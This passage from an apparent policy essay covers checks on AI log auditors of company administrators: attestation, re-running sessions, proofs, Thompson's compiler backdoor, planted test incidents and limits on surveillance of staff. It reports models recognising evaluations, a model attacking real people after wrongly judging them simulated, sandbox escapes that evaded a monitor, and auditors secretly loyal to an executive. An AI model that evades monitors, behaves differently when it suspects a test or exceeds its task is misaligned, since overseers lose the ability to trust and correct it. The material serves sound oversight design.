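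A random 1 per cent sample has a more than 99 per cent chance of catching at least one altered review if there are 500, but only a 1 per cent chance if there is one. The outsider should therefore re-run every session that touches model weights, emergency accounts or log settings, and choose the random sample only after the company has handed over its signed verdicts. If the company's auditor scored a session at 0.15 and the outsider's copy scores it at 0.93, something is clearly wrong. A difference between 0.79 and 0.81 is harder to interpret, because it could be rounding or somebody could have nudged the score below a threshold of 0.80.

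The outsider also needs the auditor's weights and the staff records, which gives thieves another place to steal them. Inspectors could run the check on their own machines inside the company's building, but they would have to guard those machines from the company's administrators.

### Proofs and statistical tests

A cryptographic proof would remove the need for either a trusted chip or an outside copy. The company publicly commits to a set of weights without revealing them. With each verdict, it supplies a proof that those weights produce that verdict from the given input, and anyone can check the proof.

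Proofs take too much computing time for routine use. Karvonen and colleagues report that one 2025 system took about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, proving one token for each of ten million daily events would take about 840 years of computing. They also cite an estimate that an older system, zkLLM, would take about 41 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. Proofs might be practical for a few very serious sessions if the auditor were small and its verdicts short.

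Statistical tests take much less computation, and some need only the auditor's answers. One 2025 test that Karvonen and colleagues describe takes a single answer from the suspect model and typically 100 from a trusted copy, then ranks the suspect's answer among them by probability under the trusted model. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. If they bunch together, somebody has probably changed the model. Another test compares two collections of answers directly.

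Such tests would catch many honest mistakes, which are common enough to matter. Some companies' hosted versions of the model Kimi K2 matched a reference version only 61 to 72 per cent of the time on a rough measure of tool use. A bug in Anthropic's own service worsened its models' answers for weeks before anybody found it.

These tests are less useful against someone who knows what they measure. Karvonen and colleagues showed this with a simple statistic: how improbable each token is, on average, under the trusted model. They adjusted an altered model's temperature until its average matched the unaltered model's, and detectors based on the statistic then did little better than guessing. Their own test, which uses shared random numbers, still worked, but it would also miss a backdoor if no tested record contained the trigger.

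| Check | Published cost or accuracy | Would it reveal one altered review among millions? |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation with signed verdicts | Equipment for one physical attack cost under $1,000 | Yes, unless someone has broken the hardware |
| Re-running a sample | 300 tokens to detect a large change, up to 5,000 for a subtler one | Only if the sample includes it |
| Cryptographic proof | About 2,646 seconds a token for a small model | Yes, if the company proves every review |
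| Ranking answers against a trusted copy | About 100 trusted answers for each one tested | Almost certainly not |

Attestation with signed verdicts, plus a re-run of every high-risk session, looks like the best combination at present. An administrator who broke the hardware would still have to produce a score that matched the outsider's copy.

### Thompson's compiler

These methods all compare the auditor that ran with the approved one, but the approved one may already contain a backdoor that no inspector could find by reading its source code. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his 1984 Turing Award lecture. A program called a compiler translates the source code that programmers write into the executable file that the computer runs, and programmers often use one version of a compiler to compile the next.

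Thompson first imagined a compiler that recognises the source code of a login program and adds a secret password to the executable. The login program's source would look normal, but anyone who read the compiler's source would see the trick. So Thompson added a second trick, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both tricks into the new compiler. After compiling this version once, the attacker can delete both tricks from the source, and every new compiler built with the corrupted one will still contain them.

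A corrupted compiler could do the same to the software around an auditing model, for example by making that software skip one person's records. Inspectors would approve clean source code, the company would publish the fingerprint of the corrupted program, and the fingerprints would match every morning.

David Wheeler published his reply, diverse double-compiling, in 2005 and developed it in his 2009 doctoral thesis. Let *A* be the suspect compiler, *S* its source code, and *T* an unrelated compiler.

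1. Compile *S* with *T* to get a new compiler, *X*. It should behave as *S* specifies, though its bytes differ from those of *A* because *T* translates code in its own way.
2. Compile *S* again, this time with *X*, to get *Y*.
3. Compare *Y* with *A*, byte by byte.

If *A* is an honest compiler built by compiling *S* with itself, then *A* and *X* follow the same instructions and must translate *S* the same way, so *Y* and *A* will be identical. If *A* contains Thompson's tricks, *Y* and *A* will differ, unless *T* contains matching tricks. *T* can be slow and have other faults as long as it compiles *S* correctly. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers without knowing which one the checker will choose as *T*.

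Wheeler's method works only if compiling the same code always gives the same result. Even then, a match shows only that the program corresponds to its source. If the source openly includes an instruction to ignore the chief executive, *Y* will include it too.

### Repeating the training

Wheeler's method works well for the software around an auditing model but only partly for the model itself. The model's weights correspond to the executable, and the training data, training program and random starting numbers to the source. A second firm could repeat the training from the same source on its own machines. If an insider had replaced the finished weights or secretly changed the training program, the second firm's model should lack the change.

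Rounding makes the comparison much harder. Small differences build up during training, so two firms that train honestly on different chips will probably end up with different weights. They might get an exact match by using identical chips and a fixed order of calculation, but then any fault in those chips would affect both firms. If the weights differ, the firms can compare only how the models behave, and they may miss a hidden trigger. Repeating the training of a frontier model would also be extremely expensive, though it might be affordable to repeat only the last stage, in which a company adapts an existing model for auditing logs.

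False labels are worse because they are part of the training data. The second firm would train on the same 100 records that excuse an executive, and so would reproduce the loyalty.

Using one model to build the next is a closer parallel to Thompson's compiler. Forethought describes how an AI workforce could make the next generation of models secretly loyal to a chief executive, and how those models could pass the loyalty on. Having an unrelated model prepare the training data again would help, as Wheeler's second compiler does, because the attacker would have to corrupt both. But two honest models would write different examples, so developers couldn't check for an exact match.

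### Whom an outsider still has to trust

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, tested how much an approved fingerprint proves about what a program does. They built a small imitation of an Apple service that authenticates photographs, with two versions of the server program, and added both fingerprints to the log of approved software. Both versions passed every check and returned identical pictures for 27 photographs. But one also kept about 48 kilobytes of data, from which the researchers could reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version of the photograph almost perfectly. They do not claim Apple does this. An auditor that ignored one executive would pass the same checks if its approvers had missed the fault.

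A successful comparison proves that the approved version of the auditor produced these verdicts from these records. It does not prove that this version is honest or that the records are complete. If nobody logged a theft, the approved version would still sign a valid verdict.

Even the proof of identity depends on several parties:

- The chip maker designs the hardware and certifies its keys. An insider there could certify a machine that signs false reports. Requiring reports from two makers, as Apple does for some components, means that an attacker has to corrupt both.
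- The builder compiles the software and trains the model. Reproducible builds let outsiders check the compiling, but they have no equally good way to check the training.
- Whoever holds the keys for signing approved releases can approve an altered auditor. Apple holds this power over its own system. A company auditing its staff should divide these keys as it divides approvals of changes to the auditor. Outside firms can also take on part of the checking, and InfoQ (2026) reports that DigiCert, which issues digital certificates, is providing independent attestation on Google Cloud.
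- People with access to the machines can attack the hardware directly.
- The outside firm has to make the comparison every day and report a mismatch even when the company is paying its fees. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw a firm's accreditation, which would add another overseer.

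## Secret tests of the auditor and divided control over it

Signed verdicts can prove that the approved auditor read the record of a theft and gave it a high score, but not that anybody acted on it. A company can check by staging a theft and seeing whether anyone responds. If the people who run the auditor can't tell staged thefts from real ones, the tests also give them a reason to take every alert seriously.

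### Counting the till

The economist David Rahman set out the theory behind such tests in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012). A draft he circulated under the same title in 2010 begins with Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to count the till every night and tell her whether the money matches the bills. Only Bob knows whether he counted. If Ann pays him the same wage whatever he reports, he can skip the counting. If she pays a bonus for one answer, whether match or mismatch, he will always give that answer.

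In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others she pays him only if he doesn't. Bob now has to count the till to know which answer will earn his wage.

Suppose Ann takes money one night in five, and Bob would pay $10 to avoid counting the till. If he always reports that the till is fine, he earns his wage four nights in five. If he counts, he earns it every night, so counting is worthwhile if a fifth of his wage is more than $10, which means a wage above $50. If Ann took money only one night in 100, the wage would have to be above $1,000.

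In Rahman's formal model, paying the monitor more for the rarer answer avoids most of this expense. The monitor's effort costs 1, and the worker behaves properly with probability *μ*. The monitor earns 1/*μ* for correctly reporting good behaviour, 1/(1 − *μ*) for correctly reporting bad behaviour, and nothing for a wrong report.

average pay for checking = *μ* × 1/*μ* + (1 − *μ*) × 1/(1 − *μ*) = 2

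The monitor keeps 1 after subtracting the cost of checking. Always guessing "good" also earns 1 on average, so slightly higher pay rates are enough to make checking the better choice. If the principal (Ann, in the restaurant) stages misconduct 5 per cent of the time, each correct report of it pays 20 times the cost of checking. At 1 per cent, each pays 100 times the cost, but the average payment for checking stays at 2.

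Rahman also used the model to show how oversight can avoid an endless chain of monitors. If the monitor departs from the job in a way that some staged act would expose, the principal can stage that act and withhold the monitor's pay. If no one's actions could expose the departure, the monitor's reports must still distinguish good workers from bad ones as well as before, so the departure does no harm. Different departures may need different staged acts, which matters a great deal for an auditor that protects one person.

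The scheme works only if the monitor cares about the pay and the principal can credibly promise it, including some very large rewards. The monitor must not know when misconduct is staged, so someone else has to give the secret instructions, and the worker must not tell the monitor about them. Rahman acknowledges the contracts' "overt failure to be collusion-proof".

Employers used tests like these long before anyone wrote down the theory. Airport security services put images of bombs on screeners' X-ray displays, and internal police investigators have dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen patrol officers to see who would hand them in.

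### When the monitor is a model

An auditing model earns no wage and doesn't get bored, so it needs no incentive to keep reading records, but the person who controls it needs one to act on its alerts. A head of security, for example, can investigate an alert properly or simply close it. A board could make that person's bonus or job depend on how the department responds to staged thefts.

Secret tests should work on a controller who is lazy or overworked, or whom a friend asks to drop an alert after the event. If nine out of ten severe alerts about model weights come from tests, a controller who drops one without knowing whether it is real has a 90 per cent chance of dropping a test. Real thefts of weights are so rare that a company can easily stage more than actually happen.

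A controller who plans with an administrator to steal a frontier model's weights knows which account they will use and when, so the controller can suppress the alert the theft triggers and handle all the others perfectly. Bonuses won't help much, because few can compete with what a buyer might offer for the weights.

*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) models this kind of collusion as a chain of guardians who have no ethical motives, where any two neighbours can make a corrupt deal. It concludes that monitoring is impossible if rewards and punishments are limited. Real security departments also employ honest people, like Hurwicz's intervenors, so the result is a warning against relying on rewards and punishments alone.

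Tests can still expose a corrupt controller they fail to deter if the controller suppresses alerts about more than the planned theft. For example, a rule that discards every alert about the backup account between 01:00 and 03:00 will also discard the alert from a test that uses that account at 02:10.

### How to plant an incident

A planted incident is a staged violation that the people under test don't know about. Suppose a board committee hires an outside firm to run planted incidents. The firm recruits a volunteer administrator and places a decoy file on a storage server. The file has the name and size of a set of model weights but contains random numbers. At 02:10 one night, the volunteer copies the decoy to an outside disk.

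The volunteer should use real commands on a real account, because this also tests the machines that write and carry the log entries, where an insider may have interfered. Inserting a few false entries directly in the log store would be easier, but it would skip those machines.

Very few people should know about a test, for instance the volunteer, two people at the firm and one board member. The head of security shouldn't know, nor should the chief executive, who could pass on a warning or be the person the auditor is protecting. Before each test, the firm leaves a sealed description of it with a lawyer and sends the description's digital fingerprint to a regulator. Nickolas Sharp claimed that his theft from Ubiquiti had begun as an unsanctioned security drill. With sealed descriptions, a thief couldn't make that excuse, and neither could a tester who used a drill as cover for a real theft.

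Staged thefts have to look real to reviewers as well as to the model. If they always involve a newly created account or happen in the first week of the month, the staff will soon recognise them. The firm can base them on past investigations and surround them with the volunteer's ordinary work. To test them, it can mix their records with those of real sessions and ask experienced reviewers from elsewhere to pick out the staged ones. If the reviewers do no better than chance, the staged thefts are realistic enough for people, though a model might still detect them.

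A test counts as a pass only if the response gets all the way from the log entry to a human action:

1. The entry reaches the auditing model intact.
2. The model scores it above the alert threshold.
3. The alert reaches a reviewer.
4. The reviewer passes it up instead of closing it.
5. Somebody with the authority to do so suspends the volunteer's account within a fixed time, such as an hour.

The share of tests that pass is the end-to-end detection rate. The firm should also record where each failed test stopped. If the model scored the copying at 0.93 but no reviewer ever saw it, the firm should check how the alert was routed, and retraining the model would waste money.

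The board member has to step in as soon as the account is suspended, before anybody calls the police. Frequent tests may also make reviewers slower to respond to a real severe alert, because they know that most are drills. The company therefore has to judge them on speed every time and never accept "I thought it was a test" as an excuse.

### How many tests are enough

If somebody suppresses a random share *q* of alerts, and an honest system would pass every test, then

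chance that *k* tests all pass = (1 − *q*)ᵏ

If 5 per cent of alerts are suppressed, the chance that all 60 tests pass is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent. Sixty tests a year is a little more than one a week.

| Share of alerts suppressed | Chance that 60 tests all pass | Tests needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.001% | 14 |
| 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 55% | 299 |

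However, even an honest system fails some tests, and these failures can make deliberate ones hard to detect. If the system normally passes 80 per cent, it will pass about 48 tests out of 60, give or take 3. Suppressing 5 per cent of alerts lowers the expected number to between 45 and 46, which is well within ordinary variation. The firm therefore needs to stage both subtle thefts, to measure the auditor's skill, and blatant ones, which are much better for finding suppression. An honest system would almost never miss a blatant theft, so a single failure is suspicious.

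A thief has no reason to suppress alerts at random. If the controller suppresses only the chief operating officer's alerts, tests that never imitate that officer will find nothing, however many the firm runs. Even if each test imitates a random member of a group of 200 that includes the chief operating officer, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of 60 tests will imitate that officer. One well-made test imitating each powerful person would be far more useful for the effort. This approach also fits Rahman's result that each kind of departure may need its own staged act, and the trials in which Lamerton and Roger's auditors detected nothing when they did not know whom a model was loyal to.

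To test whether the auditor reports a theft by an executive, someone has to stage one using the executive's account. An executive who knows the date can arrange for the auditor to work properly that day, so executives could instead agree in their contracts that the firm may act under their names at unannounced times. Some will refuse, and the board should probably take note of those refusals.

Brief interference is harder to detect. If a controller suppresses alerts for only one hour in a year, 60 tests at random times have about a 0.7 per cent chance of catching it. Signed records of the settings are much better for this because they cover every hour.

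### Models that notice tests

The model may recognise a planted incident even if no human reviewer does. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) describes recent tests of frontier models by the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to the technical report behind it (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), many of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

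One of the tests was an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

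The 96 per cent figure measures how often Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test, not how often it would recognise staged thefts in a company's logs. A model can consider that possibility without believing it, and if it does so just as often with genuine records, it is not distinguishing them from staged ones. The figure also comes from tests of the model's own conduct, whereas a log auditor reads mostly routine records of other people's conduct. To learn whether an auditor can spot planted incidents, the testing firm would have to compare how often the auditor suspects a test in staged sessions and in real ones.

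Researchers have written convincing tests before. In one study, four models from 2025, including GPT-5, did little better than chance at telling staged coding sessions from real ones. Newer models may well do better, so a company should repeat this comparison with each new version of its auditor.

It also matters whether noticing a test changes what the model does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of Anthropic's automated behavioural audits of the model, measurements of its internal activity linked a belief that it was being tested to a specific choice it made. For three earlier Claude models, the figure was between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

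When a log auditor suspects that it is being tested, the danger depends on whether somebody has corrupted it. An auditor secretly loyal to someone could flag that person's thefts when it suspected a test and excuse them otherwise, so the company would see a perfect test record. An honest auditor has no motive to do this, but it might mistake a real theft for a drill and give it a low suspicion score.

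Something close to this second mistake occurred during a security test that AISI ran in July 2026, when an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software supplied to them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Telling an auditor to treat every record as real is therefore sensible but not enough. The company could also add signs of a drill to some staged records, such as a file name containing "exercise", and check that the scores don't fall.

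Another AISI result is more relevant to log review than the 96 per cent figure. AISI told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models, according to 凤凰网. The model's safeguards were switched off, and the figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which it refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

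Like that monitor, a log auditor sees what people did but not what they were thinking. An administrator who used a capable model to plan a theft might leave a trail that looks far more ordinary than anything a human volunteer would stage alone. Volunteers should therefore stage some of the planted incidents with help from a strong model.

### Several auditors with different interests

When only one auditor is tested, whoever controls it has a single target to protect. A company could instead run its own auditor and let an outside evaluator and a government body run theirs on the same logs. The company wants to prevent theft but also to avoid embarrassment. The evaluator's reputation suffers if it misses a theft that somebody else finds, and the government worries about weights reaching a foreign rival. An executive who wanted to hide a theft would have to corrupt or deceive all three.

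Let *m* be the chance that each auditor misses a theft on its own, and let *c* be the chance that some shared problem makes all of them miss it. If any one auditor can raise the alarm, then with *n* auditors

joint miss rate = *c* + (1 − *c*)*m*ⁿ

The table uses *m* = 0.3.

| Number of auditors | Joint miss rate if *c* = 0 | Joint miss rate if *c* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 12.4% |
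| 5 | 0.2% | 10.2% |

If the chance of a shared failure is 10 per cent, adding auditors cannot bring the joint rate below 10 per cent. Going from three auditors to five lowers it by about two percentage points, whereas halving *c* with three auditors lowers it to 7.6 per cent. A company that has two or three auditors should therefore spend its money on making them different rather than on adding more.

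Language models do make the same mistakes. In Flynt's test, eight out of ten models wrongly suspected the same innocent employee. A company that picked three of those ten at random would have had a 47 per cent chance of getting three that all suspected him, and no chance of getting three that cleared him. Järviniemi and colleagues also found behaviour similar to Mythos 5's in models from other developers. Neither result gives a value for *c*. Flynt's comes from one episode and concerns a false accusation, not a missed theft, and the models in the AISI study were acting as attackers. But both suggest that buying auditors from different developers doesn't make their errors independent. A careful company would measure *c* with its own planted incidents.

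Auditors can also fail together if they all read the same incomplete records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which Claude had got into real outside systems. The search found three cases, but the AI agent it relied on overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August 2026 while gathering material to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, and a scan of the missing transcripts found a fourth case. Even three excellent auditors would have missed that case if they had all read the original collection.

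Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the four known incidents again but no others of similar or greater severity. The known incidents served much as planted ones would, because missing them would have shown that the search was inadequate. Preparing records for an outside evaluator exposed a gap in the company's own search, which is a modest point in favour of using outside evaluators.

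### Leaks, disagreements and collusion

Each additional auditor gives more people access to logs that show where the weights are and how the company guards them. If each holder of the logs had a 2 per cent chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one such leak among three holders would be nearly 6 per cent. The incident during AISI's own testing shows that good intentions don't remove the danger.

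Gomez and colleagues treat this as a basic trade-off, because auditors with deeper technical access can give better assurance but create more security risk. Their options for reducing the risk include clean rooms, tiers of access, and limits on how long and how fast an auditor can read. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material only to part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An outside evaluator could likewise run its auditor inside the company's building and take out only scores and fingerprints.

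The three auditors will also disagree. If their mistakes were independent, requiring flags from two of them before anyone investigates would remove nearly all the false alarms. But with *m* = 0.3, it would raise the miss rate from 2.7 per cent, when one flag is enough, to about 22 per cent. If somebody had corrupted one auditor so that it never flags the thief, the other two would both have to flag the theft, and they would fail to do so 51 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent if one flag were enough. A company could act on a single flag for copying weights or switching off logs, and require two for everything else.

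The parties may stop being rivals. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to overlook a minor lapse, and a government that depends on the company's models may want to avoid a scandal. Each party could plant incidents without telling the other two, which would make a quiet agreement to ignore alerts riskier. But this arrangement resembles Hurwicz's circle of three guards, which fails if all three collude.

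### Evaluators inside AI companies

An outside evaluator needs regular access to the company to hold an auditor, and some companies have begun to offer it. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined possible legislation for frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One of his five principles is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company. His earlier essay had proposed giving them access like an employee's. Anthropic has voluntarily committed to this and has begun working with some evaluators.

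Amodei is mainly concerned with risks from AI models, so reviewing staff logs would be an extra job for embedded evaluators, but they would be well placed to do it. They could keep their own copy of the auditor, notice when records went missing, and use their knowledge of the company to plant convincing test incidents.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a related objection to Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Karpf asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei had acknowledged in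 the essay that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of capture.

The objection is strongest against rules that only a rich company can afford to follow. Resident evaluators and three auditors would be very expensive for a start-up with 30 employees, so a law might reasonably apply only to companies whose models are worth stealing. For the auditor itself, the more serious form of capture occurs when a company chooses its evaluators, sets their terms and can dismiss them.

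Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and they did not change their conclusions. METR agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced its new arrangements for evaluators, and expects different terms in future. Anthropic seems to have behaved well, but an evaluator that found an executive's name in the logs would need protection that did not depend on the company's good behaviour.

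Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards including standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between audit firms and the companies those firms audit. A law could go further by having a public body appoint the evaluators and forbidding a company to end their access after a damaging report. The companies would then have a strong interest in who ran that body.

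## What the auditing system lets its owner do to staff

An auditing system that reads everything administrators do can also show its owner who talks to whom, who objects to decisions and who might be about to report wrongdoing. Secret tests and outside evaluators make it harder for an insider to keep the auditor from detecting misconduct, but they give staff much less protection against an owner who uses a working auditor against them.

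### From thieves to critics

Suppose an auditor holds a year of logins, commands, tickets and messages from a company's 200 administrators. The head of security asks it who opened the folder of model weights last month without a ticket, and gets three names. The head of security could then ask who has written to an outside safety group, or who has read the whistleblowing policy twice this week. The auditor would answer in seconds, with no retraining or change to its alert threshold.

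Without a model, such a search takes a lot of labour. If 200 administrators each write 50 messages a day for 250 working days, they produce 2.5 million messages, and one person reading full-time at ten seconds per message would need about three and a half years. A team of investigators could finish sooner, but one of them might refuse, or warn somebody. Cheap AI labour removes this obstacle along with the ones Shlegeris wanted to remove.

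The owner may be able to identify a likely whistleblower from the logs without reading any messages. The logs could show, for example, that an administrator emailed an employment lawyer, opened the staff handbook's page on retaliation and then met a member of the safety team for the first time.

Some designs are easier to misuse than others. Facade only scores how well a person and a resource fit together, so nobody can use it to find out who is unhappy. Its records of who works with whom could still help someone find a critic's friends. A language model that can search messages could identify both unhappy staff and a critic's friends.

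### OpenAI's search for leakers

In February 2026, The Information reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's security staff use a special version of ChatGPT to look for the sources of press leaks. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the staff give this version the text of news articles about the company's internal affairs. The tool has access to internal documents and to employees' emails and Slack messages. It suggests files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them.

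It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, and The Decoder includes no response from the company. OpenAI has also advertised for investigators who would combine data from different sources to look for insider threats, according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*.

A company has good reasons to look for leakers, since a leak can expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. But access to a document is weak evidence of leaking it. Suppose an article contains facts from three documents, which 400, 150 and 90 employees have opened, and only six people have opened all three. If one of the six was the source, the other five are innocent, and if the source heard the facts in a meeting, all six are. The search still gives the security team a reason to read all six people's messages.

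OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees that autumn shows how much can depend on the rules for contact with outsiders. On 1 October the company said an investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said the company had told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to METR. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI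 fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking details of a new model's design to The Information, and say the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter doesn't describe how OpenAI investigated them, and there is no evidence that the company used the ChatGPT tool.

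The letter describes an incident that an auditor could misjudge. It says Jasmine Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. According to the letter, she then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. The mailbox's access log alone would show an employee reading an executive's email without a current reason. To judge the event fairly, an auditor would also need her request to IT and her report to the executive.

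Korbak's case is harder because an auditor would see an employee sending sensitive material to an outside organisation, but doing so was also part of his job. The letter says OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation. Whoever writes such a policy can make safety researchers look like leakers without changing the auditing model.

### US federal workers

The best-known report of AI monitoring staff for disloyalty concerns the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team in the Trump administration. In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* reported that Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that DOGE was using AI to monitor communication software, including Microsoft Teams. Two people with knowledge of the matter said this included looking for language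 hostile to Trump or Musk, and a third source familiar with the agency gave a similar account.

Reuters could not independently confirm that anyone was using AI this way. The White House, DOGE and Musk did not respond to its requests for comment. After publication, the EPA said it was looking at AI to improve efficiency but was not using it "as it makes personnel decisions in concert with DOGE". The agency did not directly address the allegation that it was using AI to monitor workers. Fortune's *Musk's DOGE reportedly deploys AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment* (2025) described the technology as already in use at the agency, which went beyond what Reuters had established. No later evidence seems to have settled the matter.

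The report may have affected staff even if the software never ran. One manager at an agency that had put nearly 600 people on leave since January reportedly told employees to be careful what they said, typed and did. People who believe such a warning will write less down. At an AI company this would also damage security, because if administrators move their discussions to private apps, the auditor has fewer records to check a suspicious command against.

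Reuters also reported, from a single source, that the DOGE team communicated on Signal, an app that can delete messages after a set time. If both reports are right, the DOGE team left a less complete record of its communications than the staff it monitored.

### Why administrators may deserve closer watching

A company should still monitor its administrators, because they hold powers that other employees lack and a stolen frontier model could harm people who never agreed to the risk. Administrators are also relatively few, and an employer can tell them exactly what it will record before they take the job. Reading every command from an account that can copy model weights seems much easier to defend than reading the chat messages of the whole staff.

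Weak monitoring can hurt colleagues too. At Ubiquiti, Sharp altered records to make his coworkers look responsible for his theft. Trenchant fired a developer while the real thief was overseeing the inquiry. Good records that neither thief could access might have cleared the innocent people sooner.

In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and prosecutors charged him over an audio recorder hidden in an executive conference room. He is presumed innocent. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), staff found the recorder on about 30 September, plugged into the back of a television, and OpenAI determined that it had been there for about two days. Prosecutors allege that he had earlier used a productivity tool to ask repeatedly about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars.

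AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) adds that, according to a court filing, he used an employee AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. If the allegations are true, an auditor that read the questions staff put to such tools might have flagged the pattern before anybody hid a recorder. It would also have read similar questions from every assistant who books rooms or plans executives' travel.

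The same article reports that staff have complained since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 that security was too lax. Anyone who could access OpenAI's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their work, and AI agents can now search that material quickly. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps its model weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls.

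Alfozan was an engineer, and nothing in these accounts suggests that he had an administrator's powers. His case therefore supports recording everyone's access to sensitive information more than it supports reading everything administrators write. Letting fewer people open the files would also reduce the need for surveillance, because a company would have less to monitor.

### Limits on the auditor

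Google has published some of the limits it places on Facade. Kantchelian and colleagues say the system covers only potentially sensitive activity on corporate systems and describes employees with information already visible inside the company. It excludes personal accounts, general browsing and private meetings. Google also checks that certain categories of employees are not over-represented among those flagged. It explains the method to its staff but keeps the model's weights and the data values private. Google chose these limits itself and could presumably loosen them.

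An auditor of administrators could read commands, logins and permission changes but not messages. This would make it much less useful to an owner who wants to find critics among the staff, but it would also prevent a language model from comparing an administrator's stated reason with the conversation that led to the work. A reasonable compromise is to let the model read tickets and approvals, which people write for the record, and open messages only for a specific case after two people from different departments agree.

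Software can also replace names with codes and reveal a name only when an event passes the alert threshold. This prevents casual browsing, but it protects people poorly if there are many false alarms. Three false alerts a day among 200 administrators make about 1,100 a year, or five or six for each person, so reviewers would eventually learn nearly everyone's name. Reviewers should therefore see only the flagged event and its immediate context, and the codes should change regularly so that revealing one name doesn't expose a year of records.

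The most direct way to guard against the owner changing the auditor's questions is to log them. The log would record each search, who made it and why, and the security department couldn't edit it. Staff representatives or an outside firm could read a sample every month, and a search for employees who had contacted journalists would be hard to pass off as routine. As with alerts to outside recipients, the company could send out a fingerprint of each entry so that nobody could delete one unnoticed. But an owner who can export the underlying records can put the same questions to another model, so the log has to cover exports too. For routine work, the company could limit the auditor to a fixed list of approved questions.

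The auditor should have no access to some channels, including the whistleblowing line and conversations with staff representatives, regulators or an employee's own lawyer. It should not be able to see who uses these channels or when, as well as what they write. If the logs show that one administrator opened the reporting form at 14:05 and an anonymous report arrived at 14:20, the report is no longer anonymous. An outside firm could host the form so that employees can reach it from their own phones.

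A thief could try to smuggle secrets out through a protected channel. If the channel accepted only short text messages, without attachments, it would be useless for sending model weights. Someone could still send a password or describe a trade secret, but the company should probably accept that risk, because letting the auditor read the messages would deter the reports the channel is meant for.

### The law in December 2026

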